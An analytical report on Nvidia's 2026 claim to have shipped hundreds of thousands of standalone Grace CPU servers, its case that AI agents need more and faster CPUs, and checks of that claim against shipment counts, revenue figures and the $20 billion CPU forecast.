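# Nvidia's claim to have shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone Grace CPU servers, and its case that AI agents need more CPUs

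## What Nvidia said in July 2026 and what a standalone Grace server is

In July 2026 Ian Buck, a vice president at the American chip designer Nvidia, said that the company had "shipped... let's put it in the hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers." Grace is Nvidia's first central processing unit (CPU) for data centers. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs operating systems, databases and ordinary programs. Nvidia grew large by selling graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, and it often sells Grace on the same board as its GPUs. A standalone server contains CPUs but no Nvidia GPU. Buck was therefore claiming large sales in a market where Intel and AMD have most of the business.

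He made the claim while Nvidia was promoting a broader argument that data centers built for AI agents depend on good CPUs. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It triggers an action outside itself, such as running code, receives the result, and continues until the task is done. Much of that outside work runs on CPUs.

### The remark and its setting

Buck runs Nvidia's business in hyperscale computing (the largest data centers) and high-performance computing. He also invented CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's GPUs for work other than graphics. Tom's Hardware made his remark public on July 21, 2026, in *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*. A day later, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Aiming To Produce Up To 1000 Vera Racks Per Day* that Buck had made it at a technical press briefing before Nvidia's announcements that week.

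WIRED's reporter described attending a long technical workshop for a small group of journalists at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California. Buck led the sessions because Jensen Huang, the chief executive, was in Japan. The reporter's main impression was that Nvidia increasingly wants customers to see it as a supplier of CPUs for agents. GamesBeat's *Welcome to the house that built Vera Rubin*, written by another guest, says Nvidia ruled out questions about finances and geopolitics that day. Shipment numbers aren't strictly financial, but the rule may have discouraged journalists from pressing Buck for a better figure.

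The accounts differ slightly on the date of the visit. Tom's Hardware and WIRED both put it in mid-July, the week before they published. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* gives Monday, July 20, as the day Buck spoke to reporters, possibly because the first reports came out that day.

Buck left out most of what a reader would need to check the figure. He gave no exact count; "hundreds of thousands" could mean anything from 200,000 to just under a million, and "let's put it in" sounds as if he was choosing a range on the spot. He also didn't say what period the total covers, so it could run from the first Grace shipments or cover a shorter time. Tom's Hardware mentions a partnership with Meta, announced in February, to deploy standalone Grace servers, but Buck names no customer in the quoted remarks. Nvidia's long post that day, July 21, places Vera, the successor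 to Grace, at the center of the company's new platform and gives no figure for Grace servers.

He also didn't define "server". Mujtaba, repeating the claim, described the servers as "just racks with Grace CPUs", which is almost certainly wrong. A rack is a cabinet that holds many servers, so this reading makes the claim much larger. Nvidia had shipped about 2.5 million Grace chips of every kind by May 2026. Even if all of them had gone into 200,000 racks, each rack would have held only twelve or thirteen, whereas the CPU-only rack that Nvidia sells for Vera holds 256.

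### What the processors in an AI data center do

A server is a computer built to sit in a data center and do work for other computers over a network. It has at least one CPU, which starts the operating system, moves data in from storage and the network, and runs the owner's software. Most servers have no GPU, because tasks like running a web shop or a payroll database have little use for one.

CPUs and GPUs are fast at different kinds of work. A CPU has a modest number of powerful cores (Grace has 72). Each core can run its own program and is good at long chains of instructions in which every step depends on the one before, such as checking whether a file exists, opening it, reading the first line, and choosing what to do next based on what the line contains. A GPU has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Running a language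 model is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers, which splits up well into identical small operations, so the model runs on the GPU.

GPUs still need a CPU in the same machine, called the host CPU, that assigns them work. For years, this was the main use of CPUs in AI data centers. According to WIRED, GPUs remain the main hardware for training and running models, while CPUs organize data flows, networking and other software tasks around them.

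A socket is the place on a circuit board where one CPU goes, so a "dual-socket" server has two CPUs working as one computer. A tray is a drawer that slides into a rack, and one tray is not always one server. GamesBeat photographed a Vera tray with eight CPUs, so counting trays would give a much smaller number than counting pairs of CPUs.

### The forms in which Nvidia sells Grace

Nvidia sells the same 72-core chip in several arrangements. It uses the word "Superchip" for some that include GPUs and for one that doesn't, so the word alone doesn't show whether a product is standalone.

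| Product | Grace CPUs | Nvidia GPUs | Standalone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 Grace Hopper Superchip | 1 | 1 (Hopper) | No |
| GB200 Grace Blackwell Superchip | 1 | 2 (Blackwell) | No |
| GB200 NVL4 | 2 | 4 (Blackwell) | No |
| GB200 NVL72 (a full rack) | 36 | 72 (Blackwell) | No |
| Grace CPU Superchip | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Grace CPU C1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Hopper and Blackwell are two successive generations of Nvidia's data center GPUs. Grace is the host CPU in products that combine it with these GPUs. A customer who buys an NVL72 rack gets 36 Grace chips whether or not they wanted an Nvidia CPU, so the total number of Grace chips shipped is a poor measure of demand for Grace by itself.

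The Grace CPU Superchip joins two Grace chips through a direct link that carries up to 900 gigabytes of data a second. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the module has 144 cores and up to 960 gigabytes of memory, and the processors and memory together draw 500 watts. Nvidia calls it the "heart of a two-socket server". A server also needs a case, power supplies, storage and network cards, which other manufacturers often supply. If Nvidia delivered modules and its partners built them into servers, Buck may have been counting modules and calling them servers. That would barely change the number, since a server of this type has one module, but a "shipped" module may not be running in a data center yet.

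The C1 has one Grace CPU with 72 cores and up to 480 gigabytes of memory. Buyers can configure the chip and its memory to draw between 140 and 250 watts. Nvidia aims the C1 at cloud providers, storage systems, telecom companies and content delivery networks, whose servers keep copies of websites and videos close to users.

Nvidia's description of its product line supports counting only these two products as standalone, because it distinguishes "standalone single- and dual-socket servers" from integrated CPU-GPU systems and dense rack-scale equipment. However, both CPU-only products have PCIe connections, the standard slots for plug-in cards, so a server maker can add GPUs to a board that Nvidia shipped without any. Such a machine would no longer be standalone in the sense used here, and it is unclear from Buck's remark how he would classify it.

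If "servers" means single- and dual-socket machines, 200,000 of them would contain between 200,000 and 400,000 Grace chips, depending on the mix of C1s and Superchips. Any comparison of Buck's number with a count of chips is therefore uncertain by up to a factor of two.

### One agent task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), gives a real example of the work that an agent makes for each processor. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software. The task then runs roughly as follows.

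1. Codex, which is an ordinary program, assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of the tools available, a note on the current folder, and the user's request. This is CPU work.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text. This too happens on the CPU.
3. The GPU runs the model on those tokens. The output is a tool call, a request for one action outside the model. Here it is a short command to print the contents of the README.
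4. Codex runs the command on a CPU, inside a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the command can do, for instance which folders it may write to and whether it may use the network.
5. Codex adds the text of the README to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model. The CPU does this as well.
6. The GPU runs the model again on the longer prompt. If the output is another tool call, such as a command that writes the diagram into the file, the CPU runs it and the loop continues. If the output is a message to the user, the turn is over.

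*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a paper on the architecture of agent systems, divides the GPU's work into "prefill", in which the GPU processes the prompt, and "decode", in which it generates the answer token by token. Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed and decode by memory speed. The paper lists the CPU's tasks as routing, retrieving documents, building the prompt, running tools, and checking the results against rules. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, describe the same alternation between GPU and CPU work. They treat it as the difference between agents and a conventional chatbot, where the CPU has much less to do between answers.

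In Bolin's account, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, and the prompt grows with each one. Codex only adds to the end of the prompt, so the system can reuse its computation on the earlier part instead of having the GPU repeat it. The CPU's work on tools can't generally be reused this way. Printing a file takes almost no CPU time, while running a large program's tests can keep several cores busy for minutes.

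The CPU that runs an agent's tools may not be in a data center. In the command-line version of Codex that Bolin describes, tool calls such as running tests happen on the user's own computer, while the provider's machines handle the model and the software around it. Codex also has a cloud version, where a data center CPU runs the tools. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that each task in this version gets its own isolated sandbox with a copy of the user's code, and that a user can start several tasks in parallel. Greater use of agents therefore doesn't raise demand for server CPUs at a fixed rate, because the increase depends on where people choose to run the tools.

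### From the loop to the argument for CPUs

In this loop, the model can't take its next step until the tool has finished. In a post of July 7, 2026, Nvidia argued that a slow CPU therefore delays the agent and may leave an expensive GPU idle. Nvidia concluded that the speed of each core matters most, because extra cores can't shorten any single step. This is an argument for faster CPUs. Nvidia makes a different argument for more CPUs in a post for developers, where it calls for high core counts to run thousands of agents and sandboxes at the same time.

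A GPU in a data center usually serves many users, so it can work on another agent's prompt while one agent waits for its tests to finish. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* recommends this kind of overlap. One agent's delay leaves a GPU idle only when too little other work is ready, for example because the CPUs are so overloaded that many agents are stuck at once. How often that happens has to be measured, because the structure of the agent loop doesn't determine it.

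### Two questions to keep apart

Buck's remark and Nvidia's argument about agents appeared together in the July coverage, but they raise separate questions. We can judge how many standalone Grace servers Nvidia has sold from company statements, market data and known customers. Finding out whether agents need more CPU capacity than data centers would otherwise install requires measurements of agents at work.

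Buck told reporters that customers had used standalone Grace machines for "backend, data-rich operations, like the data processing," not to run web servers or rent out cheap cores in the cloud. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia saw this demand before the recent rise of agents. Grace sales could therefore be as large as Buck said without being evidence that agents need more CPUs.

Even if agents need many more CPUs, buyers could get them from Intel and AMD, whose x86 processors still bring in the vast majority of data center CPU revenue, according to WIRED. Tom's Hardware reports a shift from as many as eight GPUs per CPU toward one GPU per CPU in some cases. Nvidia's GPU racks already include one CPU for every two GPUs, so for customers with those racks, the question is how much CPU capacity agents need beyond what the racks provide.

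## How Nvidia's public account of the CPU changed, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Nvidia presented Grace mainly as a chip for scientific computing and a companion to its GPUs. By the spring of 2026 it was presenting Grace's successor, Vera, as a CPU for AI agents. This affects how to interpret Buck's figure, because customers who bought standalone Grace servers in the earlier years did so before Nvidia made its argument about agents.

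### Grace in 2022

Nvidia unveiled Grace Hopper, its first module with both a CPU and a GPU, in April 2021. Early customers included the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, according to AIwire's *Nvidia Introduces Arm-based Grace Server Designs for AI, HPC, Cloud*. Both run supercomputers for research.

On March 22, 2022, Nvidia announced the Grace CPU Superchip, a module with two Grace chips and no GPU. In the press release, reproduced in AIwire's *NVIDIA Introduces Grace CPU Superchip* (2022), Nvidia described it as a processor for AI infrastructure and high-performance computing (HPC), which means large scientific and engineering calculations. Nvidia was more specific about HPC, explaining that HPC programs need fast cores, enough memory for each core, and high memory bandwidth (the amount of data a processor can move to and from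 memory each second).

Nvidia was already pitching Grace for AI. Huang spoke of "AI factories", his term for data centers that turn data into AI output, and said Grace would "shine as the CPU of the world's AI infrastructure". But the release contains nothing about tool calls, sandboxes or any other work that a model might offload to a CPU.

Nvidia advertised CPU-only Grace servers from the start, before anyone could buy one. It wrote in the same release that server makers could configure the Superchip "as standalone CPU-only systems" or add one, two, four or eight GPUs. Two months later, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, it presented four reference designs, which are plans that server makers can adapt. One of them, HGX Grace, had only CPUs, and the other three included GPUs. Nvidia planned to have the first systems on the market in the first half of 2023. Neither announcement gives an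 order figure for the CPU-only servers.

Nvidia was also careful not to alarm customers who used Intel or AMD processors. Paresh Kharya, a product director, told reporters at Computex that x86 was "pretty much all of the market of Nvidia's GPUs today" and that Nvidia would support both x86 and Arm. Every type of server planned for Grace was already available with x86 processors. Brian Kelleher, who ran hardware engineering, said Nvidia would focus on x86 platforms one year and Arm platforms the next.

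### March 2026: agents become the reason to buy CPUs

Huang presented the Vera CPU on March 16, 2026, at GTC, Nvidia's conference in San Jose. "We never thought we would be selling CPUs standalone," he said, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote. He added that Nvidia was now selling a lot of them and that standalone CPUs would certainly become a multi-billion-dollar business.

Taken literally, his remark is wrong because it doesn't fit the 2022 announcements, and it makes the demand look more sudden than it was. He may have meant that nobody at Nvidia expected CPU-only servers to become a large business, which is plausible, since they were one option among several.

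Huang explained the demand by saying that "AI needs CPUs for tool use". He argued that people tolerate slow computers, but agents need their tools to be as fast as possible. He expected storage systems to face the same pressure, because agents would send the database queries that people used to send.

In the press release that launched Vera that day, Nvidia (2026) called the chip "purpose-built" for agents and for a training method called reinforcement learning, and said no earlier processor had been. It quoted Huang as saying, "The CPU is no longer simply supporting the model; it's driving it." Buck described the reverse when he told reporters at the conference that "the GPU tells the CPU to go run it", where "it" is a program the model has just written (transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026*, 2026). Buck's description matches the agent loop. The CPU drives the model only in the sense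 that a slow CPU can hold up the loop.

Buck's account also weakens the claim that Nvidia built Vera for agents. He told the reporters that Nvidia started with "an excellent CPU to be married with our GPUs", and that the qualities needed for that job also suited agents. By this account, Vera began as a host CPU. That is probably closer to the truth than the release, because a new processor takes years to design and Nvidia would have had to begin before agents were in wide use.

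Buck's most detailed example came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In his example, the task is to write a program that computes the Fibonacci series. The GPU runs the model, which produces the code. A CPU then opens a sandbox, starts a copy of Linux and a Python interpreter, runs the code, and scores it on, for instance, whether it crashed. The score has to get back to the GPU before the next round of training can use it.

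Buck acknowledged that some of this waiting is avoidable. While the CPUs score the latest attempts, the GPUs can train on results from the previous version of the model. He said this has a limit, because the model drifts if too much of its training data comes from older versions of itself. That makes training a stronger case for fast CPUs than serving users, where a GPU can process another person's request in the meantime. Buck also said that trainers may have to cut off a program that takes too long to compile, and the model then learns less from the attempt.

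Nvidia argued for large numbers of CPUs as well as fast ones. In the March release, it said that a rack with 256 Vera CPUs could sustain more than 22,500 separate environments at once, each at full performance. The rack has 22,528 cores (256 chips with 88 cores each), so the figure seems to be a count of cores, with one environment on each, rather than the result of a test with agents.

### From cores per dollar to tokens per dollar

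Nvidia (2026) wrote in a May 18 post, revised in August, that agents were creating "a new CPU moment in the AI factory". On May 31 it followed the March launch with a second press release, "NVIDIA Unveils Vera, the CPU for Agents", mainly to announce companies that planned to adopt the chip. Nvidia (2026) also proposed in this release a different way to judge whether a CPU is worth its price: "AI factory economics are shifting from cores per dollar to tokens per dollar".

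Cores per dollar is the number of cores a buyer gets for each dollar spent on CPUs. It suits a cloud company that rents cores to thousands of customers who mostly want them cheap. Tokens per dollar is the output that a data center's models generate for each dollar spent on the whole site, including the GPUs. CPUs are a small part of that spending, so a large increase in their price raises the total only slightly.

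In March, Buck talked about a data center with perhaps $30 billion of GPUs, and said he wasn't going to "skimp on the CPU side" and let the GPUs sit idle. Nvidia didn't publish a calculation to go with this, so the following figures are hypothetical. Suppose ordinary CPUs for the site cost $1 billion, and faster ones with the same number of cores cost $2 billion. Suppose also that the GPUs are busy 80 percent of the time with the ordinary CPUs, and that their output is proportional to the time they are busy.

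| | Ordinary CPUs | Faster CPUs, GPUs wait less | Faster CPUs, GPUs wait as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPUs | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost of CPUs | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $31 billion | $32 billion | $32 billion |
| Time GPUs are busy | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Cores per dollar (ordinary = 100) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Tokens per dollar (ordinary = 100) | 100 | 104.1 | 96.9 |

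The faster CPUs are half as good by the old measure. By the new measure, they pay for themselves if they keep the GPUs busy more than about 82.6 percent of the time, an increase of less than three percentage points. Huang said in his keynote that a one-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years even with no computers in it. If the hardware lasts five years, adding its share of that cost, about $13 billion, lowers the threshold to 81.8 percent.

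All of this assumes that the GPUs are idle because they are waiting for CPUs, and that faster CPUs shorten the wait. GPUs can also be idle because of slow networks, faults or a lack of requests, which a better CPU doesn't fix. If the assumption fails, the buyer has spent another $1 billion and gets about 3 percent fewer tokens per dollar, as the last column of the table shows.

Even if the assumption holds, the buyer could spend the extra $1 billion on twice as many ordinary CPUs. That should work if agents are queuing for a free core. The buyer needs faster cores only if the GPUs are waiting for steps that software can't split among cores. So tokens per dollar is a good argument against buying too little CPU capacity, but it doesn't settle whether the buyer should choose Vera.

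### Buck's concession

At the March session, a journalist remarked that Huang had avoided presenting Vera as a direct replacement for x86 processors. Buck didn't dispute this. He said Nvidia would build only one model, or SKU, of Vera, and "the world is not going to be served by one SKU of CPU". Other companies would keep making x86 chips. He also said that Vera is "not designed to be a dollar-per-vCPU chip". A vCPU is the small share of a processor that cloud companies rent out, so Buck was conceding that price per vCPU still matters in much of the cloud business and that Vera would do badly on that measure.

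This is one of the more useful things anyone at Nvidia said about its CPUs in 2026, because it went against the company's interest in making the market look as large as possible. Tom's Hardware reported in July that most data center work still consists of "legacy" tasks, and expected that to continue for several years. Tokens per dollar doesn't suit every customer in Nvidia's own May release either. The release quotes the president of the New York Stock Exchange, which plans to use Vera in a system that processes more than 1.1 trillion messages a day. Speed is valuable there, but the number of tokens is mostly irrelevant.

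Heise's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* reported a much bolder ambition in May, with a sales target of $20 billion for Vera's first year. The two positions are compatible if Nvidia can lead in revenue by selling an expensive chip to a fairly small group of very large buyers, but they give different impressions of how much of the CPU market Nvidia expects to win.

Nvidia's attitude to x86 had changed since 2022, though it hadn't dropped its promise of support. Buck told reporters in March that Nvidia and Intel were making progress on technology to connect x86 processors directly to Nvidia's GPUs. Two months later, Nvidia advertised Vera as faster than x86 chips and described the standalone Vera servers from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as "the first standard CPU option beyond x86". The claim to be first depends heavily on the word "standard", because Supermicro was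 already among the manufacturers Nvidia named in 2022 for its Grace designs, one of which was CPU-only.

### The July launch and the investors

In July, Nvidia launched Vera Rubin, the platform that combines Vera CPUs with its new Rubin GPUs. Zeus Kerravala, an industry analyst, describes the briefings in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026). Nvidia now explained its change of measure as part of the industry's history. It said that while cloud companies set the requirements, the number of cores on a server CPU grew about ninefold, but the speed of a single core only doubled. According to Nvidia, the resulting chips were good for ordinary cloud work but poorly suited to agents, whose steps often have to happen one after another. This is a fair description of the trade-off, but cloud companies chose it because they wanted more total work at lower cost, and many still do.

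Hannah Coutand of Nvidia told the analysts that the company "didn't set out to go win CPUs". She said it had noticed that the CPU was becoming a bottleneck and had designed a better one. This is a third account of Vera's origins, somewhere between Buck's description of an excellent host processor and the March release's description of a chip "purpose-built" for agents.

Nvidia also had a financial reason to talk about CPUs that month. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's market value had fallen by around $1 trillion from its peak earlier in the year, while investors were buying shares in CPU makers such as Intel. An investor who believed that agents would shift spending from GPUs to CPUs had a reason to sell Nvidia and buy Intel. Nvidia could answer that it was a CPU company too, and citing "hundreds of thousands" of standalone servers would help make that point.

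Nvidia was already making the argument about tools and sandboxes at GTC in March, and Vera was in production by then, so the company had committed to the chip well before. The fall in its share price therefore can't explain the whole message, and more likely affected how prominently Nvidia presented its CPUs in July. The rally in Intel's shares isn't independent evidence that agents need more CPUs, because investors had been hearing the same claims from the companies that sell CPUs.

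### After Huang

Nvidia announced on November 12, 2026, that Huang, the main spokesman for this message, had resigned as president, chief executive and board member. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. She told investors on an earnings call that "our ambition will not change" (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*) and that it was "business as usual" (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

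That was accurate for CPUs. Nvidia's November 17 results release quoted Kress as saying that the product roadmap was on track. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives the full list of highlights, which includes a design for running agents in which Vera Rubin systems run the model, Vera CPUs carry out the agent's actions, and separate chips monitor its behavior. The list also names several AI companies and cloud providers building with Vera. But the release came five days after the resignation, too soon for a new chief executive to have changed much.

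The day before the results, Nvidia had announced a rack of 192 Vera CPUs for scientific computing. Buck, again the company's spokesman, talked about simulations that have to keep large datasets moving. Nvidia named climate models and molecular dynamics among the uses and described them as "unaccelerated" workloads, meaning programs that don't use GPUs. Apart from a mention of "agentic science", Nvidia could have made the same case for Grace in 2022. The March release had also included HPC, at the end of a list of uses that began with reinforcement learning and agents. Over the four years, Nvidia came to lead its argument with agents but still cited the older uses.

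### How far to trust the statements

Nvidia's press releases are reliable on some points, such as which products it offered and when, but less so on its predictions. Each Vera release ends with a legal notice that lists "forward-looking statements", which may turn out to be wrong. In March the first item was Huang's slogan, "the CPU driving the model". In May it was his prediction that AI agents will be the largest users of computing. In these notices Nvidia treats its central claims as expectations rather than established facts. This doesn't mean it doubts its own argument, because companies write such notices to protect themselves from lawsuits.

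In the summary of its May release, Nvidia lists Anthropic among the AI labs "planning to adopt" Vera, which suggests that Anthropic has already decided. Nvidia later lists it among the customers "exploring" Vera, and finally writes that Anthropic "is evaluating" whether to add it. The weakest of these descriptions is the safest to rely on.

Both releases give figures for Vera's speed, but neither gives a separate sales figure for standalone servers or the share of time that GPUs spend waiting for CPUs. The tokens-per-dollar argument depends on that share.

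## Shipment counts, revenue figures and market data

The total number of Grace chips shipped is the simplest check on Buck's figure, because Nvidia can't have put more chips into standalone servers than it shipped altogether. In a press release on May 31, 2026, Nvidia said Grace had "nearly 2.5 million shipments to date". Tom's Hardware and Mujtaba both later wrote that Nvidia had shipped over 2.5 million. The difference is small, but Nvidia's wording makes 2.5 million an upper limit for the end of May, while the later coverage treated it as a minimum.

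Nvidia didn't say what it counted as one shipment. It was writing about CPUs, so it most likely counted chips, and the calculations below assume it did. If it counted each two-chip Superchip as one shipment, there would be more chips in total and Buck's claim would be easier to accept.

### Buck's range as a share of all Grace chips

Buck's range of 200,000 to 999,999 servers would use this much of the 2.5 million:

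| Standalone servers | With one CPU each | With two CPUs each |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 8% | 16% |
| 500,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 999,999 | 40% | 80% |

The two-CPU column is probably closer to the truth because the two-chip Superchip has had longer to sell. Nvidia announced the Superchip in 2022 and was still calling the single-CPU C1 "new" when promoting it at a later Computex show.

At the top of the range, four out of five Grace chips would have gone into machines without GPUs. That is hard to believe when Nvidia's best-selling product is a rack with 36 Grace chips, and the company's own production figures rule it out.

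### How many chips the GPU racks leave over

On August 27, 2025, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was making about 1,000 racks a week and expected to make more as it added capacity. If these were all NVL72 racks, they used about 36,000 Grace chips a week. The release of May 31, 2026 came a little under 40 weeks after the call.

The table below shows how many of the 2.5 million chips remain after subtracting those in the racks made during those 40 weeks, at three average production rates. Only the first rate comes from Nvidia. The table assumes that Nvidia shipped the racks about as fast as it made them.

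| Average racks per week | Grace chips in those racks | Chips left over | Most two-CPU servers possible | Most one-CPU servers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.42 million | 1.08 million | 540,000 | 1.08 million |
| 1,300 | 1.85 million | 650,000 | 325,000 | 650,000 |
| 1,500 | 2.14 million | 360,000 | 180,000 | 360,000 |

The average of 1,300 racks a week is a rough guess based on Nvidia's sales. Its quarterly revenue rose from $57 billion in autumn 2025 to $82 billion in spring 2026 and $96 billion the next quarter. If rack production started at 1,000 a week and grew at the same rate, it averaged about 1,300 over the period. That may be too high, because some of the revenue growth came from networking equipment, whose sales nearly tripled in the year to spring 2026.

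Another estimate implies more racks. Dean McCarron is president of Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments. He said in Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU* that Nvidia was on track to deliver close to 4 million CPUs in its GPU systems in fiscal 2027, which began in late January 2026. That is about 77,000 a week, enough for over 2,100 racks. If Nvidia made 1,000 racks a week until the fiscal year began and over 2,100 a week from then on, about 345,000 chips would be left over, close to the figure in the last row. Nvidia probably increased production more gradually, which would leave more chips over.

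All of the server numbers in the table are upper limits, because the leftover chips also had to supply Grace Hopper modules, smaller Blackwell systems, and the racks that Nvidia shipped before the August call, at 36 chips per rack. However, Buck spoke about seven weeks after the May release, so his total may include some servers that the 2.5 million figure doesn't.

If most standalone servers have two CPUs, a total above about 540,000 is therefore very unlikely, and the low end of Buck's range, perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 servers, fits best. A large share of C1s would allow a higher number. Even 200,000 two-CPU servers need 400,000 chips, which is possible only if rack production averaged less than about 1,470 a week. Buck's claim is plausible on these figures, but without much margin.

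Counting GPUs gives a less useful check. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year* that Huang, in his GTC 2025 keynote, put Blackwell shipments to the four largest American cloud companies at 3.6 million. If all of those GPUs were in NVL72 racks, they came with 1.8 million Grace chips. Adding the 1.42 million or more from the racks made after August 2025 gives at least 3.2 million, well above Nvidia's total for every kind of Grace product. Many of the GPUs must have gone into machines with x86 processors, or else the 3.6 million included orders that Nvidia hadn't yet delivered. Huang's figure may also have counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs.

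The production rate gives another reason to reject Mujtaba's reading of "servers" as "racks". At 1,000 racks a week, Nvidia would need almost four years to make 200,000 racks of any kind, and it was using that capacity for racks with GPUs.

### CPU revenue in Nvidia's results

Nvidia's accounts don't list CPUs separately. Until the spring of 2026, the company divided its data center revenue into computing, which included CPUs, and networking. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), on May 20, Colette Kress introduced a division by type of customer. The hyperscale group covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the ACIE group covers AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. A Morgan Stanley analyst asked how the "surprising CPU number" Kress had given was split between the two groups. Huang explained the groups at length but didn't answer the part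 about CPUs.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Total revenue | Data center revenue | What Nvidia told investors about CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (call on May 20) | $82 billion | $75 billion | "Visibility" to nearly $20 billion this year |
| Second (call on August 26) | $96 billion | $89 billion | Grace revenue above $5 billion over 12 months |
| Third (results on November 17) | $116 billion | $108 billion | CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028 |

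The August statement is the most useful because it describes past sales. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that revenue from Grace over the previous 12 months exceeded $5 billion. Nvidia's total revenue over those four quarters was about $303 billion, so Grace accounted for slightly under 2 percent of it, assuming Grace revenue was not much more than $5 billion.

Kress didn't specify whether the $5 billion includes the Grace chips inside GPU racks. It probably does, because she called it the revenue of "our Grace CPU" before turning to Vera "as a stand-alone product". In that case, revenue per chip was fairly low. A year of production at 1,000 racks a week uses almost 1.9 million Grace chips, so Nvidia would be assigning at most about $2,700 to each one, and less if it made more racks. If she meant only standalone sales, Nvidia was already earning much more from CPU-only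 servers than its other statements suggest.

When Nvidia sells a rack, the customer pays for a system with GPUs, CPUs and networking, and Nvidia decides how much of the price to count as CPU revenue. McCarron made a similar point when he said that reaching $20 billion depended on customer demand and "pricing/revenue allocation".

### The forecast of $20 billion

Many reports in 2026 said that Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of standalone CPUs. The number comes from the May call, where Kress and Huang described it differently. In her prepared remarks, Kress said Nvidia had visibility to "nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year". Vivek Arya of Bank of America then asked whether this covered only standalone Vera CPUs or also those sold with Rubin GPUs. Huang replied, "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU."

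According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia later corrected this, saying the figure includes Grace and Vera processors in Superchips and NVL72 systems as well as standalone ones. The $20 billion is best read as a forecast for all of Nvidia's server CPUs, because Kress's wording matches the clarification and Huang was answering without a script. Tom's Hardware took "this year" to mean fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. Heise described the $20 billion as revenue from Vera in its first year, which leaves out Grace.

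By then, Asuncion (2026), in *NVIDIA Says Its CPU Revenue Sits Outside the $1 Trillion Forecast*, an article for investors, had already used Huang's version to argue that the $20 billion would be new money. Nvidia had forecast $1 trillion in revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin products between 2025 and the end of 2027. Huang told another analyst on the call that "we didn't include any Vera CPU, standalone CPU in that number". This may well be true of standalone Vera, but the full $20 billion doesn't necessarily come on top of the $1 trillion, because much of it could be for chips inside racks already included in the forecast.

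Leaked Morgan Stanley estimates put the price of a Vera chip at around $5,000 for large customers who buy it as part of a rack. At that price, the $20 billion forecast equals 4 million chips, and McCarron expected Nvidia to put nearly that many CPUs into GPU systems anyway. He concluded that the forecast implied only "some moderate upside" in shipments. Many of the 4 million would be Grace chips, which seem to bring in less than $5,000 each, so standalone sales may have to fill a larger gap than his comment suggests. Still, Nvidia could largely meet the forecast by selling GPU racks, so it is weak evidence of demand for separate CPU servers.

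By August, Kress was more cautious. She said, "We continue to see demand for approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs." She now referred to demand instead of revenue and no longer gave a year. In May she had said that Nvidia was on course to become "the world-leading CPU supplier", but in August she said it would be "one of the world's leading server CPU suppliers".

The change made sense, because half of the fiscal year was over. Grace had earned a little more than $5 billion in a full 12 months, and Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Vera to its main partners, so the first half can't have contributed much more than $5 billion. To reach $20 billion by January, Nvidia would have needed roughly $15 billion or more of CPU revenue in six months, or about 3 million chips at $5,000 each. That looks difficult but not impossible, because McCarron had expected most sales to come near the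 end of the fiscal year.

Asuncion had written in July that the August results would show whether Nvidia reported CPU revenue separately. Investors got Kress's spoken figure for Grace, but no figure for standalone sales. The summary of the November call in AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings* repeats Nvidia's expectation that total CPU revenue will more than double in fiscal 2028 and adds that demand for CPUs far exceeds supply. It doesn't include CPU revenue for fiscal 2027, so "more than double" could mean more than $40 billion or much less.

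The shortage makes demand harder to judge from sales, because when a company sells everything it can make, its revenue reflects how much it could supply. Nvidia also has to choose between selling its CPUs alone and putting them in GPU racks. At the leaked price, 36 Vera chips sold alone bring in about $180,000, while the same 36 chips let Nvidia complete a rack worth millions. If CPUs are the scarce part, Nvidia has a strong reason to fill the racks first, and standalone sales could stay low even if many customers want standalone CPUs. Nvidia doesn't face this trade-off if GPUs are the scarce part.

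### The $20 billion from Vera Rubin

In November, Nvidia reported a second figure of about $20 billion, which is easy to confuse with the forecast. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the whole Vera Rubin platform earned this amount in its first quarter of shipments. The figure covers actual sales and includes the Rubin GPUs, which account for most of the value.

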